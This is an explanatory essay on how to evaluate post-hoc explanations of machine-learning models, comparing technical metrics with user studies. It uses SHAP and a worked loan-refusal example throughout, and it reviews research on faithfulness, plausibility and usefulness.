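# Judging model explanations by use: interpretive and technical evaluation, and case studies that compare an explainer with SHAP

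## What SHAP computes, and two ways to judge an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate program, called an explainer, produces it afterward from the model and that output. Explainers are mostly useful when the model is too complicated to read directly, as with a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. For tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature such as age or income, the most widely used explainer is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

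Researchers judge explainers in two broad ways. In technical evaluation, they compute properties that require no human input, such as faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In interpretive evaluation, they test whether people who read the explanation draw correct conclusions from it and do their task better.

A refused loan shows why both matter. A bank's model gives each application an approval score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves those that score 0.50 or more. One applicant scores 0.20. The loan officer is a practitioner, someone who uses or maintains the model at work. In other settings, a practitioner could also be a fraud analyst, a clinician or the model's developer. The applicant is an affected person, someone subject to a decision that uses the model's output. Either may want to know why the score was so low, and in some places the applicant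 has a legal claim to an answer. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) partly attribute the demand for explanations to such rules, including the adverse action notices required by the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Dividing a score among the features

SHAP produces a feature attribution, which gives each feature one number for its contribution to the model's output. These numbers are Shapley values, from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of the others. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

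Let there be $d$ features, let $S$ be a set of features whose values are known, and let $v(S)$, the value function, be the model's expected output when only those are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out $i$. The difference at the end is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features became known in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ would come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore an average over orderings.

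Suppose the bank's model uses only income and savings. With neither known, the expected approval score is 0.60. With income known it is 0.50, with savings known 0.40, and with both known it is the applicant's actual score, 0.20. Two features can become known in two orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
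| Savings, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

SHAP assigns −0.15 to income and −0.25 to savings, which together account for the whole drop of 0.40 from the starting point of 0.60 to 0.20. Low income alone lowers the model's output by 0.10, and low savings alone lower it by 0.20. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the two occur together, and the formula splits it evenly between them. The calculation doesn't use the approval threshold of 0.50, so SHAP would return the same two numbers if the bank moved the threshold to 0.30.

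The method is appealing because its formula is the only one that meets three requirements, as Lundberg and Lee proved for additive explanations, which add up one number per feature. The attributions plus the starting value must equal the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall (consistency). Exact calculation needs the value of every subset of features, $2^d$ in all, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Practical versions sample the subsets, as KernelSHAP does for any model, or use the model's structure, as TreeSHAP does to get exact values for tree ensembles.

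### What stands in for an unknown feature

The uniqueness proof takes the value function as given, and the example simply supplied its four scores. In practice they have to come from somewhere. A model needs a value in every column, so an explainer cannot leave savings blank. It fills the gap with substitute values and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ contains the applicant's values for the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains substitutes for the rest, drawn from the background distribution. A different background distribution gives different attributions for the same model and applicant.

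The simplest background is a fixed baseline, a single reference row that supplies every missing value. It needs one model run per subset, but somebody has to choose the row. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary that choice can be with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. A baseline of averages removes this discrepancy, but it creates an unrealistic reference person who is half male and half female.

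A marginal background draws the missing values from other rows of the data, ignoring the known ones. For the refused applicant, the explainer keeps the income, takes savings from randomly chosen applicants, and averages the scores. Some of these combinations may never occur in life. A conditional background avoids this by taking savings only from applicants with the same income. The rows are then realistic, but the distribution is hard to estimate because few people in any dataset match on several features at once. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the data shares. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that conditional values are highly sensitive to such sparsity and can produce counterintuitive attributions.

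When the features are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. Otherwise, they can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit because it correlates with features that the model does use. Crediting an unused feature may be a fault, but it may also be useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features.

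They argue that the choice between marginal Shapley values, which describe the model, and conditional ones, which also describe the data it learned from, depends on the purpose. They offer one test in support of each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. This result nearly follows from the definition, since in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and the test removes that distance. No applicants took part. In the second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

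The name SHAP covers both the conditional and marginal forms. Lundberg and Lee defined their values by conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns those expectations into marginal ones. KernelSHAP uses a marginal background by default, while TreeSHAP offers a marginal version and one that approximates the conditional form. Usage still varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, whereas Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight variants that differ only in the background.

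Even within one variant, the explanation depends on whose rows make up the background. If the bank drew them only from approved applicants, the starting value might be 0.80 instead of 0.60, and SHAP would then have a drop of 0.60 to distribute. It would be explaining why the score is below the average for approved applicants instead of the average for all applicants. The explanation also depends on chance, because software usually works with a sample of the data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used backgrounds of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials, to explain one confident refusal by a neural network trained on German credit data. In one run, the top features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a rerun with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

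### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also returns a number per feature, but it finds the numbers by fitting a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates many altered copies of the case being explained, each with some features absent, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and usually capping the number of features the linear model may use. The coefficients are the explanation. They are meant to match the model near this one case, a property called local fidelity, but the fit need not be exact even there. If LIME used the four scores from the loan example and halved a copy's weight for each absent feature, it would give income −0.167 and savings −0.267 from a starting value of 0.644.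 These add up to 0.21, while the model's score is 0.20. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression yields Shapley values under one particular weighting, which forces it to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. With that weighting, the same four scores again give −0.15 for income and −0.25 for savings.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with $4,000 more in savings, the bank's model would have approved the loan. Unlike an attribution, it refers directly to the threshold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and alter future ones. When the affected person can make the change, the explanation offers recourse, a way to reverse the decision.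 There are usually many changes that would reverse a refusal, so the methods need criteria for choosing among them. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the usual ones: the change should flip the decision, be small, involve few features, avoid features nobody can alter, and result in a realistic applicant. These criteria often conflict, and even very similar methods can recommend quite different changes for the same applicant.

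### What the technical measures reward

The easiest way to compare explainers, or versions of the same explainer, is to compute a score. Deletion and insertion tests are among the most common measures of faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) introduced them for image classifiers. A deletion test removes features in the explanation's order of importance and tracks the model's output for its original prediction. The faster that output falls, the better the explanation scores. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a faster rise scores better. The area under the resulting curve summarizes each test in one number.

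In the loan example the model predicts a refusal, so the test tracks one minus the approval score, which starts at 0.80. Removing savings first, following SHAP's ranking, lowers it to 0.50 and then 0.40. Removing income first would lower it to 0.60 and then 0.40, a slower fall and a worse test score. The test score depends only on the order of removal, so an explanation that gave savings −0.39 and income −0.01 would score the same as SHAP's.

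The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature, the same problem that arises in choosing a background distribution. Sarpong and Commey add that deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a sharp drop may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the feature's importance. One remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted features and measure how much accuracy it loses, but this requires a new training run for every point on the curve.

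A related measure, infidelity, takes the size of the attributions into account. It perturbs the input, uses the attributions to predict how far the output should move, and averages the squared error of that prediction. Yeh and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, together with max-sensitivity, which measures stability. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation that any small change to the input, within a chosen radius $r$, can bring about:

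$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Lower is better, and a good score means that two nearly identical applicants would get nearly identical explanations. The measure does not test whether those explanations are right, and Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that returned the same constant for everyone would get a perfect score. Some researchers use the average change instead of the largest, which hides rare but severe jumps. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so that an explanation may change when the output does.

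Sparsity measures give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to understand. One version divides the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 when only one feature has a nonzero attribution and $\sqrt{d}$ when all $d$ features have attributions of equal size. The loan explanation scores 1.37 against a maximum of 1.41, so it is hardly sparse. Another version, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) calls complexity, turns the attributions into shares and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An explanation that attributed the whole refusal to the wrong feature would score perfectly on both versions.

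An explainer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight SHAP variants. One, which draws its background only from cases with particular model outputs, did best on sparsity and insertion but had the worst average rank on sensitivity. They also had people review cases with these explanations. The reviewers did not rate explanations with better technical scores as clearer, and were not more confident in their own decisions when using them.

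### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual terms for describing the choice between computing scores and studying people. It sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that serves as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the general type of explanation, but also acceptable when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. For the bank, it would mean running deletion tests on a file of past refusals. Stefanowski finds that this level dominates the literature.

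In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task using the explanations. The participants can be members of the public, which makes the experiment cheaper and the sample larger. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. In a forced choice, they see two explanations and pick the better one. The bank could recruit volunteers, show them SHAP charts for invented applicants, and count how often they predict the model's score correctly.

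Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who do the real task, using either that task or a shortened version of it. For example, loan officers would decide real applications with and without the explanation, and the bank would compare the quality of their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the explanation with ones written by people, to see how much those help others do the same task. They consider application-grounded evaluation the most direct evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, and the hardest to obtain.

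Technical evaluation is the same as functionally grounded evaluation. Interpretive evaluation needs people, and its strictest form is close to application-grounded evaluation. The match is looser because the intended readers include people affected by a decision, who have no professional task for an experiment to reproduce. For example, a refused applicant may use an explanation to decide whether to save for a year and apply again. Simulation tasks count as interpretive evaluation to the extent that the participants and their questions resemble the intended readers and theirs. Preference studies mostly fall outside it. In one that Stefanowski describes, 148 people looked at pictures of animals, each with up to six explanations of how a neural network had recognised the animal, and chose the explanations they thought best. The study is human-grounded, but participants didn't have to draw any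 conclusion that could turn out to be wrong.

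## The argument for judging explanations by their use, and the case for technical tests

The case for interpretive evaluation rests on three premises. People want explanations for a purpose. Something made for a purpose is good to the extent that it serves that purpose. And a good technical score does not reliably predict that an explanation will serve its purpose. If all three are true, the way to judge an explanation is to give it to the people who need it and see how well they do the task they need it for. Few critics dispute the first premise. They mostly argue that an explanation can please or even help its reader and still be bad because it is false.

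### Explanations as means to an end

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) defends the first two premises most explicitly. It starts from a principle of instrumental rationality, that given an end, one ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. Anyone choosing an explainer therefore has to decide what needs explaining, to whom, and why, before asking which method fits.

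The explanation a loan applicant needs depends on her background and her goal. If she knows nothing about machine learning and asks why the bank refused her, she needs a high-level account of how her details led to the refusal. A description of the model's internal processes would not help her. Another applicant, interested in machine learning, might want both, so knowing that the reader is an applicant doesn't settle what to explain. Buchholz considers counterfactual explanations suitable for contesting a refusal but not for getting approved next time, because they ignore how one change causes others. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets her length of employment, which may lower her score. Because an explanation's suitability depends on the goal, a single quality score that ignores the goal can't capture it.

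Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" Is Not a Technical Term*, reach a similar position on practical grounds. They would judge an explanation by its role, its audience's knowledge, and what the system can report about its own reasoning. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer needs to know how the software interpreted its inputs, while the passenger needs to know that the car was trying to save a life. A court needs the rule behind the decision so it can assign responsibility. An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to the others.

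Others focus on the reader because of what explaining involves. They usually cite Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which brought social science research into the field. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) draw on it to claim that explaining is communication, often over several turns, in which two parties establish common ground. Its success depends on the recipient as much as on the content.

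A more radical version comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; published in English in 2026) starts from Wittgenstein's idea of language games. People learn what a word means from the situations in which others use it, and no set of rules fixes every future use. A neural network also learns its categories from examples. Demichelis concludes that it is a mistake to look for the rule by which a network calls one picture a cat and another a dog, and that explanations can only be partial interpretations. Finding out whether an explanation has worked requires asking the people it was for, including the communities affected by the system, since an account that satisfies a scientist may mean nothing to them.

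This argument suits image classifiers and language models better than the bank's model, whose inputs already have names such as income and savings. It also sets a weak standard of success, because Demichelis holds that only people's subjective sense of understanding can be evidence that they have understood. Gilpin and colleagues cite Langer's 1978 experiments, in which people often let someone go ahead of them at a copying machine after hearing a "reason" that had the form of one but no content. If an empty explanation can satisfy people, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have understood, so the test has to be whether the conclusions they draw are correct.

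### Do technical scores predict usefulness?

One half of the third premise, that technical scores cannot guarantee usefulness, is easy to establish, because an explanation can score perfectly on sparsity or stability and still be wrong. It is harder to say whether the scores predict usefulness in practice, because few researchers run both kinds of evaluation.

For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. The researchers answered 25 of the paper-question pairs by hand and agreed with the model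 on 88% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

Only about a quarter of the papers behind the 11% figure were primarily about post-hoc explanations. Another 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, often for scientific reasons. A user study would make little sense for much of that work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Even so, the imbalance is large, and it extends to conferences on computer vision and language processing, where they put the share of papers with user studies at just under 20%.

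They also surveyed people who use explainers. The main results cover the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. Most of the 34 had used feature attribution, and 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, but five of those eight expected them to be, because the explanations matched what they already thought. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. About 71% of the group worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about users in banks or hospitals.

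Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore technical measures because nobody has shown that these measures matter for their work. That may be right, but their survey had no question about it. Someone who doesn't know how to check an explanation might welcome a better technical test as much as a user study.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran both kinds of evaluation on the same explanations. They used a neural network that recognizes emotions in photographs of faces, and three explainers that rank pixels by importance: plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. For each explainer, they hid all but the top-ranked pixels, showing between 5% and 60% of the image. They asked 62 crowd workers whether each face was happy or angry, and gave the same masked images to the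 network.

The workers were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's performance on the masked images gave no consistent ranking, and plain gradients scored best at some mask sizes. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that measures computed without people do not represent what is useful to people.

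However, the workers were judging the face, not the network. The pixels that help a person recognize a smile may not be the ones that led the network to its answer. An explainer that only traced the outlines of a face could do very well on this test while revealing nothing about the model. So the experiment shows that computed and human scores can diverge, but its human score does not measure understanding of the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar divergence in a comparison of SHAP variants that is closer to real use, though in ratings of clarity and confidence.

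Studies with people can go wrong too if they replace the real task with an easier one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared two tasks that used the same pictures of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the actual task, 102 other people made that judgment themselves. Some worked without help, some saw the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Each participant who got explanations saw two kinds, one showing four similar meals as examples and the other listing the ingredients that the AI had recognized. The AI was simulated and gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

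| | Proxy task (predict the AI) | Actual task (judge the meal) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with examples | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in accuracy and a preference for examples. A researcher who relied on people's preferences in the actual task would have chosen ingredients, which made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people doing the actual task found the lists of ingredients tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead. They couldn't do this in the proxy task, which required them to study the explanation.

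They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they had simulated the AI, so the explanations had no real model to be faithful to, and the study cannot show whether faithfulness predicts good decisions. It does show that interpretive evaluation has to measure performance on the real task, since preference and prediction can both point to the wrong explanation.

The same experiment illustrates how hard it is for people to improve on an AI's judgment. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The AI alone would have been right 75% of the time. This pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 effect sizes (measured comparisons) from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse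 than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, but reduced it when the AI was better.

An update by the same research group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), confirms this with newer systems. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 effect sizes. In the 171 cases that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Both results varied greatly between experiments. These averages cover AI assistance in general and do not isolate the effect of explanations. But they undermine the common assumption that a person given an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it will decide well.

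### Why usefulness is not enough

The simplest objection to judging explanations by their use is that false ones can pass the test. They can at least persuade people. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

False explanations can also help by accident. Suppose the bank's explainer named a random feature for each refusal, and loan officers checked that entry against the applicant's documents. They would catch some typing errors, and their decisions would improve. Compared with giving officers no explanation, the explainer would appear useful, even though its output contained no information about the model. Researchers can detect this by giving another group placebo explanations. An explainer that always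 names savings is harder to detect. As long as savings drive most refusals, officers who rely on it will do well, and it would beat a random placebo. But if the bank retrained its model and savings no longer drove most refusals, the explanations would become mostly wrong, and officers would have no warning.

Evaluation is also difficult when people use explanations to find problems that nobody has thought of. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that fairness measures only cover attributes someone has chosen to measure. They describe a hospital whose hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience, although the job was to enter patient data into a computer. An explanation might reveal such a rule, but evaluators could hardly have prepared a question about it with a known answer. In such cases the reader depends on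 the explanation being faithful, and Madsen and colleagues warn that false but convincing explanations create unsupported confidence in a model.

#### Plausible explanations

These problems get worse with one popular way of involving people in an evaluation, which is to measure plausibility, or how closely an explanation agrees with the one a person would give. Researchers either ask people to rate explanations or calculate the overlap between the features an explainer picks and the features people pick. A common overlap measure divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

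Suppose a loan officer would justify a refusal by income, savings and time in the current job, but the bank's model relied on income, savings and postcode. If explanations are scored by their overlap with the officer's reasons, a faithful explainer that names the model's three features scores 0.5, because two of the four features across both lists match. An explainer that names time in the job instead of postcode scores a perfect 1, but only by leaving out the model's use of postcode, which is what the officer most needed to know.

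Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue that plausibility should therefore never be the goal. People assume that an explanation reflects how the model decided, and an explainer tuned for plausibility can break that assumption without anyone noticing. Between people, how sensible an explanation sounds usually indicates how sensible the decision is, so a strange explanation is a warning. Even with a truthful explainer, users lose that warning if the model's mistakes come with explanations as convincing as those for its correct answers. Users who then accept every recommendation can do no better than the AI alone.

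This argument opposes one measure and leaves room for others that involve people. Jin and colleagues want explanations to be truthful, and want implausible ones to coincide with wrong decisions. They also want explanations to be useful, which includes helping people and AI together outperform either alone. Their objection applies to measuring agreement or persuasion, and hardly applies to a study that measures whether loan officers catch the model's errors.

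#### Defining a correct explanation

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) pose a deeper challenge in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that no test, with or without human participants, can properly evaluate an explanation until someone has defined what a correct one would be for the given purpose. Their main evidence is the suppressor, a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome but helps a model by removing noise from another feature.

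One of their examples, about age and blood pressure, can be worked through with simple numbers. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, blood pressure also rises with age, and the disease is equally common at all ages. A good model subtracts the effect of age from the reading. If a young patient has the disease, it might raise her blood pressure by 2 points relative to the average while her youth lowers it by 3, so her reading is −1. The model calculates −1 − (−3) = 2 and correctly flags her. Marginal SHAP gives −1 to blood pressure and +3 to age.

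The attribution describes the model's arithmetic exactly, but it could easily mislead a doctor into thinking that the patient's age is the main sign of disease and that her blood pressure is reassuring. The attribution would also pass a deletion test, since replacing her age with the average changes the output from 2 to −1. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to suppressors, and that whether Shapley values do may depend on the value function.

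They do not think studies with people can solve the problem alone. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern the expert doesn't know about, or accept a wrong one because it fits a prior belief. They would rather first find out what information users need, then turn that need into a formal problem and test explainers on artificial data for which the right answer is known.

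The blood-pressure example supports both sides of the debate. A faithful attribution misled the doctor, as advocates of interpretive evaluation say can happen. But we can tell that the doctor was misled only because we know how the data were generated. An interpretive evaluation needs a known correct answer, and for a question like "Is age a sign of this disease?" neither the model nor the doctor can provide one. A good interpretive evaluation therefore includes the formal work that Haufe and colleagues call for. Because their own process begins with users' needs, the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

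#### Keeping unfaithful explainers from users

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, take the strictest position, arguing that an explainer that proves unfaithful in their tests should not be shown to users, even if users trust it. The tests use models that are sums of separate parts, so the true contribution of each part is known. When a part combines several features, there is no true contribution for each feature alone, so they group those features and compare the explainer's total for the group with the true total.

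The study tested SHAP, LIME and three other explainers on thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones. SHAP did best, but all five began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew. This makes the rule difficult to apply literally, because banks and hospitals use post-hoc explainers for models with many features and interactions, where all five had trouble. Someone has to decide how much error is tolerable, and that depends on what the reader will do with the explanation.

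### Faithfulness as an entry condition

One compromise is to require faithfulness first and then choose the most useful of the faithful explainers. Jin and colleagues propose something close to this, and Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as typically necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a counterfactual explanation that an applicant would have succeeded if she were younger may describe the model perfectly but be useless to her.

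Sokol and Vogt turn the idea into a procedure modeled on software testing. Engineers test each component alone, then in combination, and then check whether the whole application meets its users' needs. Researchers could likewise test an explainer's output computationally, test the chart or text that presents it with users, and then test the complete system. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and a wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective. Testing the parts separately lets researchers tell whether a user study went badly because the numbers were wrong or because the chart was confusing. It also saves money, because user studies are expensive and hard to repeat, while anyone can calculate another technical score later.

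Sokol and Vogt's evidence does not, however, support their claim that a new method for producing counterfactuals needs only technical tests because others have already tested that type of explanation with people. Counterfactual methods differ too much in what they recommend for user tests of one method to cover another, and Sokol and Vogt note that the results of user studies often do not transfer to a new setting.

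Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that different tests of faithfulness capture different properties, and that a method may pass some and fail others. This is another problem for the compromise, which treats faithfulness as a single property. Marginal and conditional SHAP also suit different purposes, so nobody can set the entry condition without first saying what the explanation is for.

Deliberate simplification is also a problem for tests of faithfulness. Sokol and Vogt use the example of an underground railway map, which is more useful because it distorts distances and directions. A strict test of overall faithfulness would reject it in favor of a map passengers couldn't use. Demichelis makes the point about simplification with Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers drew a map as large as the empire itself, which later generations found useless.

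But the railway map is accurate about stations and connections, which is what passengers use it for. It would be a bad map for someone deciding whether to walk. This suggests a better entry condition, which is that an explanation must be accurate about whatever its reader's conclusions depend on. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant only that her savings counted most against her. That is a fair simplification if she wants to know the main reason, but it misleads her if she wants to know whether her income mattered, because SHAP attributed −0.15 of the drop to income. This condition depends on the task, so whoever sets it has to study the reader before running the technical test.

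Faithfulness may even be unnecessary in some cases. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a user who wants to know only whether to rely on a particular output. A customer's confirmation that a payment was genuine might help a fraud analyst more than any account of why the model flagged it. That confirmation seems to be evidence about the payment rather than an explanation of the model. If so, an explanation is sometimes the wrong thing to offer, and a study that compared only explainers would not show this.

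In practice, technical tests are better at excluding bad explainers than at ranking good ones. An explainer that credits features at random should be rejected before loan officers spend time on it. But there is very little evidence that small differences in deletion test scores affect anyone's decisions, so coming second on such a test is a much weaker reason to reject an explainer.

### Explanations that improve no decision

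All of this assumes that the reader can use the explanation. A refused loan applicant may have no use for it, because she has borrowed the money elsewhere or because the refusal rests on something she cannot change. If explanations mattered only because they led to better decisions, the bank would have no reason to give her one.

Buchholz's account allows a different answer, because true belief can be an end in itself. In one example, an applicant called Anne thinks the bank refused her because her salary is too low, but her application actually contained transposed digits. If Anne wants her beliefs to be true, an explanation that corrects this one is useful to her whatever she does next. Interpretive evaluation still works here, but it has to measure whether she now understands the refusal, since there may be no later decision to measure.

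Demichelis comes closer to saying that people are owed an attempt at explanation. The article insists that complete explanations are impossible, but argues that a liberal society cannot accept a failure to try to interpret systems known to discriminate against people who already suffer injustice. This moral duty to try holds whether or not any particular reader makes a better choice as a result. Because it rests on the aim of preventing harm, it gives less support to an applicant whom the bank has treated fairly and who only wants to know why it refused her.

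A better reason in her case may be that the bank should not deceive her. Suppose it tells her that it refused her because of her savings, when the real cause was her postcode. She saves for a year, happens to move house, applies again and gets the loan. Judged by her decisions, the explanation succeeded. But the bank misled her about how it had treated her, and she lost the chance to object. Measuring only whether applicants eventually got loans would miss this. Asking them why the bank had refused them, and comparing their answers with what the model had done, would reveal it.

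## Stating what each user needs the explanation for

To check an applicant's answer against what the model did, a researcher first has to decide which question she should be able to answer. "Users need explanations" is too vague to help, because no experiment could show it to be false. It becomes testable as an interpretive task: a question that a particular person must answer from an explanation, together with the action that depends on the answer. A complete statement of the task has five parts:

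1. who reads the explanation
2. what question that person has
3. what the person can do about the answer
4. what would make the answer correct
5. what an error costs

Requirements engineers, who work out what software has to do before anyone builds it, already have definitions that cover some of this. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to 2019. A later definition, by Balasubramaniam and colleagues, specifies who receives the explanation, what is explained, in what situation, and who explains it. A bank could specify all four (the applicant, the refusal of her application, a letter, the bank's software) and still be unable to tell whether its letter had worked. To find out, it needs a correct answer to compare with the applicant's, and a way to weigh one kind of mistake against another.

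### Four readers of one refusal

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations into developers, operators (who use a model's output to make decisions), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (the people those decisions are about). The refused loan involves one of each. The subject is the applicant, who scored 0.20 and needed 0.50.

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor | Developer |
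|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can I change to get approved? | Should I let this refusal stand? | Does the model put some group at an unfair disadvantage? | Did a fault in the data or code produce this score? |
| Possible actions | Save more, contest the refusal, apply elsewhere | Confirm the refusal, check a document, override the model | Clear the model or require changes | Repair the fault or leave the model alone |
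| Correct answer | A change within her reach that would bring her score to 0.50 | The decision that her true details and later repayment would justify | What the outcomes for comparable applicants in each group show | The fault that is really there, if any |
| Cost of an error | Months of saving for nothing, or giving up on a loan within reach | A good customer lost, or a loan never repaid | Continued discrimination, or a needless rebuild | Wrong scores for later applicants, or days of wasted work |

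The applicant needs to know the threshold and which changes would get her over it, such as $4,000 more in savings. The bank can check a proposed change by running the model on the altered application, but the result holds only if the model and the threshold stay the same until she reapplies.

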